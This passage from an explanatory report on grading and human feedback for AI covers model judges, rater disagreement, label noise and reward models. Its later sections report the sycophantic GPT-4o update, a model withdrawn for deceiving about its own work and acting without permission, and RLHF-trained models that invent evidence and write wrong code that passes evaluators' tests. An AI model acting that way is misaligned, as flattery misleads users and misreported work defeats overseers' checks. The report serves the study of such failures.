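| Source of the error and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
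|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, Qwen3 8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For Qwen on planted errors, the table uses the paper's detailed results, which are slightly higher than the 43% and 78% in the paper's text. Across all the real cases, including those where both revisions worked, the judge preferred the revisions made without feedback, by 55% to 33% for Gemini and 52% to 35% for Qwen.

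The automatic check is much less reliable on real cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured its agreement with people's labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which two sets of labels agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, agreeing on 90% of cases gives a kappa of 0.8. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real ones. People who complain about a real error often say that something is wrong without saying what would be right, so the check has little information to use. In some of the real cases where the judge seemed to choose badly, the check may have been wrong instead.

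The result for planted errors is more reliable but still poor. When the revision made with feedback fixed Gemini's answer and the other revision did not, the judge chose the unfixed answer 39% of the time and called a tie another 6% of the time.

When the original answer and its damaged version differed only in the error, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. But revisions differ in many ways at once, and those made without feedback contained relatively more improvements to tone, length and layout, which the judge seems to have rewarded. In a further test, Gemini again revised the answers it had not fixed, with and without the feedback. In the 123 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time.

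The grader also misses some of the same errors as the writer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one was correct. It chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it could fix without help, but 72% on errors it could fix only with feedback. A model trained on rewards from a grader of similar ability would therefore get its least reliable scores on the problems it most needs to correct.

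These results suggest that graders are more reliable when they check for something specific than when they choose the better answer in general. The automatic check that agreed well with people on planted errors was also a language model, but it was given the complaint and used to check whether the revision addressed it. A rubric likewise gives a grader something specific to check. A company could turn a user's complaint into a rubric and have the grader apply it to thousands of answers, so the user would have to supply the missing fact only once.

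Even a partial complaint helps. Telling a model only that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Naming the problem without giving the solution raised it by about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen.

Rubrics don't always bring a grader closer to human judgment, though. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared a rubric judge with a baseline judge by having both rank attempts at reproducing machine-learning results. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the pairs the two ordered differently, which is not clearly better than chance.

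### Correct work a grader rejects

A grader can also fail by being too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to approve or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks set several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommended restaurant either met them all or failed one, and a customer review on the screen always revealed the failure. They varied how much the assistant said about its own checking, from nothing to a long account in which it claimed to have verified the requirement the restaurant failed.

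Confident accounts rarely fooled the overseers, who rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they read. But the longer accounts made them reject more good ones. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described, wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest.

Chen and colleagues analyze this with two measures from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty:

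$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

*H* is the share of bad recommendations an overseer rejects, *F* is the share of good ones it rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. *d′* measures how well the overseer tells good from bad, and a lower *c* means the overseer is more willing to reject. From no account to the longest account, *d′* changed little, from 2.42 to 2.68, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers could still tell good recommendations from bad, but they required more before approving one.

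About 60% of the wrongful rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant eliminated this objection and, for Qwen3-Next 80B, the strictest overseer, cut wrongful rejections with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, Qwen's rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account grew longer. Overseers often rejected a good choice because no review confirmed one of the requirements. The rates for two Claude Opus models were much steadier, so a company can avoid some of the problem by choosing its grader carefully.

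Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, a detailed account would help the overseers catch about 7 more bad ones but also make them reject about 105 more good ones. This extra strictness is worth it only if missing a bad recommendation does at least fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Each wrongful rejection may also go to a human reviewer, whose time the grader was meant to save. Qwen's stated confidence wouldn't help identify these mistakes, since it averaged 94 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected good work and 95 when it rightly approved it.

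If used in training, a grader like this could teach a model to say less about how it reached an answer, which would leave people less to audit. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't involve training a model. It also didn't give people the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than the graders. Nor does it show how graders handle errors that the evidence doesn't reveal.

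### Errors that graders and people share

Model graders agree most with people when the question is narrow and the evidence is in the text. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), people and three models checked 390 conversations with AI companions, each for a stated risk, and labeled them safe or unsafe. Agreement between people and models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A company could reasonably leave such labeling to the best of these models if it audited a sample of the labels.

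On less clear-cut questions, model graders and people can have trouble with the same judgments. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Two model judges were best at spotting apologies and worst at deciding what had happened to the disputed claim, which was also the question on which the two human annotators agreed least. A human check on that question would not provide a dependable standard unless someone first made the rule clearer.

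Expertise helps people more when there is no clear rule to apply. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals. The researchers agreed only about 53% of the time before talking to each other, and 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team had kept only judgments made with strong confidence. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

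People can also miss what a grader misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked people to choose between the revised answers and found the choice extremely hard for them, because the answers were long and covered many specialist subjects. A rater who skims two polished revisions could make the same mistake as the grader and choose the one that looks better. The users who complained had an advantage because they knew what they had wanted or had seen the answer fail.

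A human audit is most useful when the person has information that the grader lacks, such as the booking record or what happened after the reply went out. Suppose the assistant correctly quotes the refund terms in its knowledge base, but the company changed those terms last week. A grader will approve the reply, and so will a person who sees only the same page. A support worker who opens the guest's booking can spot the error, and if that worker reports it, the company can correct the page and add the case to the grader's tests. Rereading the same transcript can't uncover facts missing from it, but it can still reveal that a grader is too strict or gives too much credit for style.

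## Do human judgments agree enough to train on?

All four views rely on human judgment, because even a company that uses models for most of its grading needs people to check the models' grades. If two qualified people would mark the same reply differently, the label depends on who marked it as well as on the reply. Airbnb's higher agreement in live work doesn't show whether workers agree with each other, because Airbnb didn't compare one worker's labels with another's.

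### What an agreement figure means

Much of the agreement between two reviewers can be due to chance. Suppose two support workers check the same 100 drafts and each passes 80 of them. They agree on 80 drafts, 70 that both pass and 10 that both fail. If each had passed 80 drafts at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, with about 64 passed by both and 4 failed by both. Their agreement exceeds chance by 12 drafts out of a possible 32, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.375. The weak agreement is easiest to see among the failed drafts, where each worker fails only 10 of the 20 that the other fails.

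If each worker had passed half the drafts and they had still agreed on 80 of the 100, kappa would be 0.6. Percent agreement therefore means little without knowing how often each rater says yes.

Kappa compares two raters who sort answers into categories. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

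$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

An ICC of 0.27 means 27% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and the rest comes from the raters. All three measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect and are about 0 when it is no better than chance.

This form of the ICC is stricter than training on preference pairs requires, because it counts one rater scoring consistently lower than another as disagreement. A rater who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same answer from each pair.

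### Clinicians judging the same chatbots

Mental health is a demanding test, because mistakes can be fatal and the raters are highly trained. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages from people in distress. After a 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists scored each answer on eight factors, using 5-point scales with a written description of each point.

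The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Raters agreed most on whether the answer showed active listening and least on "boundaries", meaning whether it was clear about the model's limits.

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, which are among those that could do the most harm. Their measure of the spread in ratings was 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

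Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed at least partly because they had different priorities. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail them. The third looked for cultural context and wanted the model to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did so, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for boundaries. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2.

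The study had only three raters, each with a different outlook, so it can't separate schools of thought in psychiatry from personal habits. All three trained in the United States. None rated an answer twice, so ordinary inconsistency could also explain some of the disagreement. But the low agreement is probably not unique to this panel. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians and found an ICC of 0.31.

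The apparently much higher agreement among OpenAI's clinicians may be partly due to chance. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, requires the share of responses the experts judged desirable, which OpenAI doesn't give. The range corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they judged half the responses desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they judged 80% desirable.

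A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences that a 5-point scale records. Two psychiatrists who score an answer 4 and 5 disagree on the scale, but both would probably call the answer desirable. The most lenient and the strictest of the three psychiatrists gave the same score only 33% of the time, and nobody knows how often they would have agreed on a yes-or-no question. The two sets of results could reflect quite similar levels of agreement.

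Clinicians can agree much more closely when the question is concrete. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. They trained together first and got feedback after every 30 conversations. All six also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, so their views may already have been more alike.

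The form also specifies how to rate the behavior that divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that doesn't remind the user that it is an AI gets a rating of "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. Raters only have to notice whether the reminder is there, not decide how much it matters. Jafari and colleagues warn that too much joint practice can replace independent judgment with conformity. That objection is fair if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists think, but a company that has already chosen a standard needs raters to conform to it.

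### People who disagree with themselves

Disagreement between people is harder to handle when their individual views aren't firm. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences that RLHF collects. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, the next page showed the chosen answer again and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

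The workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and after the swap praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate.

But the 91% figure overstates how arbitrary the choices were. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave a reason that matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only 21% of the swaps. The experiment also doesn't show that the workers would have chosen differently if asked again, because they had made their choices before the swap and the page showed them just one answer.

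The same person can give very different scores to the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeat ratings in two public datasets with 100-point scales. When one person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person gave an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0, though the requests differed mainly in wording.

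Such inconsistency doesn't always average out. In the dataset on harm, the less consistent raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. The scale itself may explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A company that treats all raters as interchangeable could therefore train a more permissive model than its more consistent raters would want.

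Replacing people with model judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers and explain why, then calmly told each one that it had picked the other answer. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could read their earlier explanations, which made the claim easy to check. When they had first answered with only a letter and no explanation, four models accepted the claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

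Open disagreement had a far larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model switched to that answer 91% of the time. This matters less for a grader that scores answers in bulk, because nobody argues with it, but it would matter if a company let staff challenge the grader's verdicts and recorded the revised verdicts as labels.

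### How much damage wrong labels do

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using about 161,000 of Anthropic's public preference pairs and reversing a random share of the labels before training. The model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

The gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of the labels wrong in a small reward model's training data, and about 33% in a larger one's. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the gap can shrink while accuracy holds steady. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and random mistakes reverse a tenth of the labels. A now wins 86% of the comparisons (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair doesn't change,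 but the gap in scores falls from 2.9 to 1.8.

A smaller gap by itself is fairly harmless, since a company can rescale the reward or lower the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Changes in the ranking are more serious. With 10% of labels reversed, the reward model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Nearly as many of those changes were toward the recorded label as away from it, so accuracy hardly changed. Retraining the model would probably cause some of these changes even without the reversed labels.

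Mistakes on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score, the small reward model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs. People presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so tests that reverse labels at random may understate the harm from real mistakes.

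A final test used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels were wrong, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the picks no better than random ones. But the faulty reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a company that watched only those scores would think it was making progress.

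Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software that flagged 39% of labels as suspicious in Anthropic's dataset, 48% in another public dataset, SHP, and under 4% in a third, HelpSteer. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong, citing the finding that the company's researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time. But if researchers and raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that about 25% of the labels were wrong. These estimates all assume that every pair has a right label, and some pairs may not.

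### Error, unstable preference and difference in values

A dataset doesn't show why two labels conflict. One of the raters may have made an error. For example, a rater who approves the draft promising a full refund, without knowing that the booking allows only half, would change the label after seeing the terms.

Ratings can also vary because the rater has no stable preference. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 had probably never had a view about greetings, and no further fact would reveal which score was right. Ghafouri and colleagues also found less extreme cases, where people seem to form a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out. For a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person gave a score of 87 and later 54, perhaps because the answer first seemed balanced and then evasive.

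The third cause is a real difference in values. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about reminders were each consistent and could defend their positions, so showing them more facts or asking them again probably wouldn't make them agree.

Disagreement caused by a badly worded question can easily look like a difference in values. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both will be consistent and they will keep disagreeing. The same happens when instructions don't specify which requests a model should refuse. Clearer wording would fix this, so a company has to ask raters for their reasons before it concludes that their values differ.

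### What one reward model does with two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what happens when a company ignores these causes and trains one reward model on all the judgments. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but isn't visible to the reward model, such as a rater's identity, mood or understanding of the question.

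In their example, an assistant for college applicants learns from its users' feedback. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, or leave it out. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, while the other 20% badly need it. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Answer | Benefit to a well-off student | Benefit to a low-income student | Average benefit |
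|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant does more good on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. The reward model scores the answer without the grant 1.39 higher. Because the assistant has no information about who is asking, training pushes it to leave out the grant for everyone.

More comparisons wouldn't help, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and not how much they need it. If the information were worth only 2 to a low-income student, its average benefit would be 0.4 and leaving it out would be the better choice, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

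Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, so with more than two answers the result isn't simply majority rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers, if people compare every pair equally often. Suppose 60% of users prefer no mention of the grant, would accept one line about it and dislike a long section. The other 40% like one line best, then the long section, then no mention.

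| Answer | Against "leaves it out" | Against "one line" | Against "long section" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| One line | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Long section | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The reward model ranks the one-line answer first, although 60% of users would prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant. This ranking is a sensible compromise here, but it depends on which answers people compared. If the long section had not been an option, the answer without the grant would have won by 60% to 40%.

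Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the one-line answer last, its count would drop to 0.40 and their favorite would win with 0.60. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a product might.

According to the same analysis, the reward model still ranks answers by average benefit if the hidden influences act like random noise that affects every answer equally. The ranking becomes unreliable when a group consistently wants something different, or when a mistake consistently favors one kind of answer.

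### Three replies to disagreement

*Reliability weighting* is a reply to error. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how accurate each rater is and which answer in each pair is truly better. The method alternates between the two estimates. Raters who match the current best guess gain influence, the guess shifts toward their labels, and the process repeats until it settles. It drops pairs that it considers ties and gives the rest a weight in training:

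$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right]$$

Here *H* measures how evenly the reliable raters split, from 0 when they are unanimous to 1 when they divide equally, and λ controls how sharply the weight changes with *H*. An even split gets a weight of 0.5, and no pair can get more than 1. The weighting is therefore mild, and most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better labels and dropping ties. In a test on one model, removing the weights left about 70% of the method's gain on the main measure. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from about 12% to 29% in one dataset and 32% in another.

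Reliability weighting improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores across two models, two datasets and three training methods, mostly by a few points or less. Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights, so the effect on larger ones is unknown. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference. If low-income students were a small minority of the raters in the college example, the method would treat their labels on the Pell Grant as evidence that they were unreliable, which would make the assistant's omission harder to correct.

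*Repeated labels* can deal with error or expose unstable preferences, depending on whom the company asks. Asking several people and averaging their scores cancels out independent mistakes. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised overall reliability from 0.269 to 0.525, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists, or 42 for the ratings of boundaries. Averaging makes scores more stable, but the result may not reflect a standard that any of the psychiatrists holds. If one rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, which neither thought the answer deserved.

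Asking the same person a question twice shows whether it gets consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items, which would keep the cost down. The company could then drop questions on which people have no real preference and reword those where the answer depends on phrasing. Whether this produces better reward models is still an open question.

*Keeping disagreement in the data* is a way to handle differences in values. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating and that the company store their ratings by outlook. A crisis service could then give more weight to ratings from clinicians who put safety first. Jafari and colleagues also recommend sending the kinds of cases on which experts disagree most to a person, which would help with any of the three causes of disagreement.

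Another way to preserve disagreement is to let people approve several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable, with three people judging each question. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two people accepted more than one answer, so picking a single winner would discard an answer with majority support.

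Chua and colleagues connect this to differences in culture and region, but the 79% figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. The result does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two would hide.

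A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data did not show which standard applied. An answer that helps with a harmful request gets a wide range of scores, because it does well on one standard and badly on the other. They judged each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, this reward model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary one. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only 2 percentage points.

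Judging by the worst case works well for harmful requests, where caution is usually right. It doesn't help with the Pell Grant question, because each answer is useless to one of the two groups. The assistant could do better by asking whether the student expects to need financial aid, if the reward model is also given the student's reply. The students' different needs would then no longer be hidden, so the reward model could learn to score a different answer higher for each group.

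## Does approval mean the answer is good?

People can agree with one another and still approve a bad answer, such as a friendly reply that promises a refund the booking doesn't allow. Language models often show a related fault, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model praises weak work, agrees with mistaken opinions or drops a correct answer when the user objects. In April 2025, OpenAI released such a model to hundreds of millions of people after test users had approved of it.

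### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. To prepare such an update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for release. The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and more recent data, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

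The new model generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced OpenAI staff also spend time talking to each new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

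Users liked the model, but a few experts had doubts that they couldn't quantify. OpenAI sided with the users. It began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

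OpenAI later called the launch a mistake and said the testers had noticed something its measurements hadn't detected. That seems right, although the testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy. The company doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so this case alone can't show how much weight their doubts deserve. It does show that a model can do well in an A/B test even though the company withdraws it within days. At Meta, by contrast, an A/B test revealed the weakness of CharacterFlywheel's version 12 after the reward model failed to detect it.

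### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and which test it lacked, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that several of the changes may have contributed. It believed that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

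The most direct test would be to train the same update without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then compare the two models. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that reward.

A simple calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the combined rewards are

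$$R_{\text{honest}} = 1.0 + 0.2w \qquad\qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.9w$$

The flattering answer wins when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.4, which means *w* is above about 0.57. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so if they had to add up to 1, the flattering answer would win once the approval weight was above about 0.36.

Now suppose one team raises the weight on approval and another lowers the weight on the primary reward.

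| Version | Primary weight | Approval weight | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| More weight on approval | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Less weight on the primary reward | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Each team, testing its own change alone, would find that the honest answer still scores higher. Only a test of both changes together would reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the combined model but had no test for sycophancy. The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its weights. In practice, a model can also learn intermediate answers, such as an honest one with unearned praise added, so the shift may be gradual.

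### The changes OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. The longer account, published a few days later, doesn't include that promise in its list of improvements, most of which concern the decision to release a model. OpenAI said it would treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try models early.

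Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model behaved. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

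OpenAI's decision to cancel Astra is consistent with its promise to block launches over deception. However, Astra had done badly on alignment tests, whereas the GPT-4o update had passed its tests and pleased its users. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now act on testers' doubts about a model that users like.

There is less evidence of progress on sycophancy itself. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was placing more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when warranted. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who found ChatGPT's flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

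Naveed and Fain (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, on three sets of questions in which the user had stated a view. Without special instructions, the model gave the answer that matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model.

### How people rate agreement

Naveed and Fain also used system prompts to create three other versions of the model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was gently supportive, and one agreed with the user almost regardless of the facts. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge, but they behaved very differently when a user pushed back or described a personal conflict.

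| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 20% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% | 59% | 41% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 72% | 63% |

They then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. People also rated the accurate version less respectful than the other three. A company that chose among the four by satisfaction would therefore reject the one that was best at keeping to correct answers.

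This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected the ratings in discussions where people could reasonably disagree. Their prompts also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed more than the disagreement itself. In a second study, 198 people used the model for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

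The two sycophantic versions also received no better ratings than the one without special instructions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated the quality of replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose as replies moved from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the replies became plainly sycophantic.

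These results suggest that users dislike flattery when they notice it, which fits the reaction to the GPT-4o update. Their ratings offer less protection against mild flattery. Training a model on such ratings would discourage gushing, but also criticism.

Agreement seems to be more harmful when people ask for advice about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who talked to the affirming model rated its responses about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. On seven-point scales, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng and colleagues later published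 in *Science* three experiments with 2,405 people, and again found that a single conversation with an affirming model reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

A user's rating is unlikely to reflect the harm a flattering answer can do. Someone who decides against apologizing, for example, may never find out how the other person would have responded. Making the flattery more obvious may not be enough, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the model without changing its effect on them.

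### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In other experiments, researchers train a model on approval and then check whether its answers have improved. The best-known example with human evaluators is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to solve programming problems. For each story question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a story answer and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

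The researchers used three rewards. For the story questions, one reward was learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another from general chatbot preferences. The programming reward checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually try only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
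|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved with any of the three rewards. With the first, evaluators judged answers wrongly 58.5% of the time after training, worse than chance. The model became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

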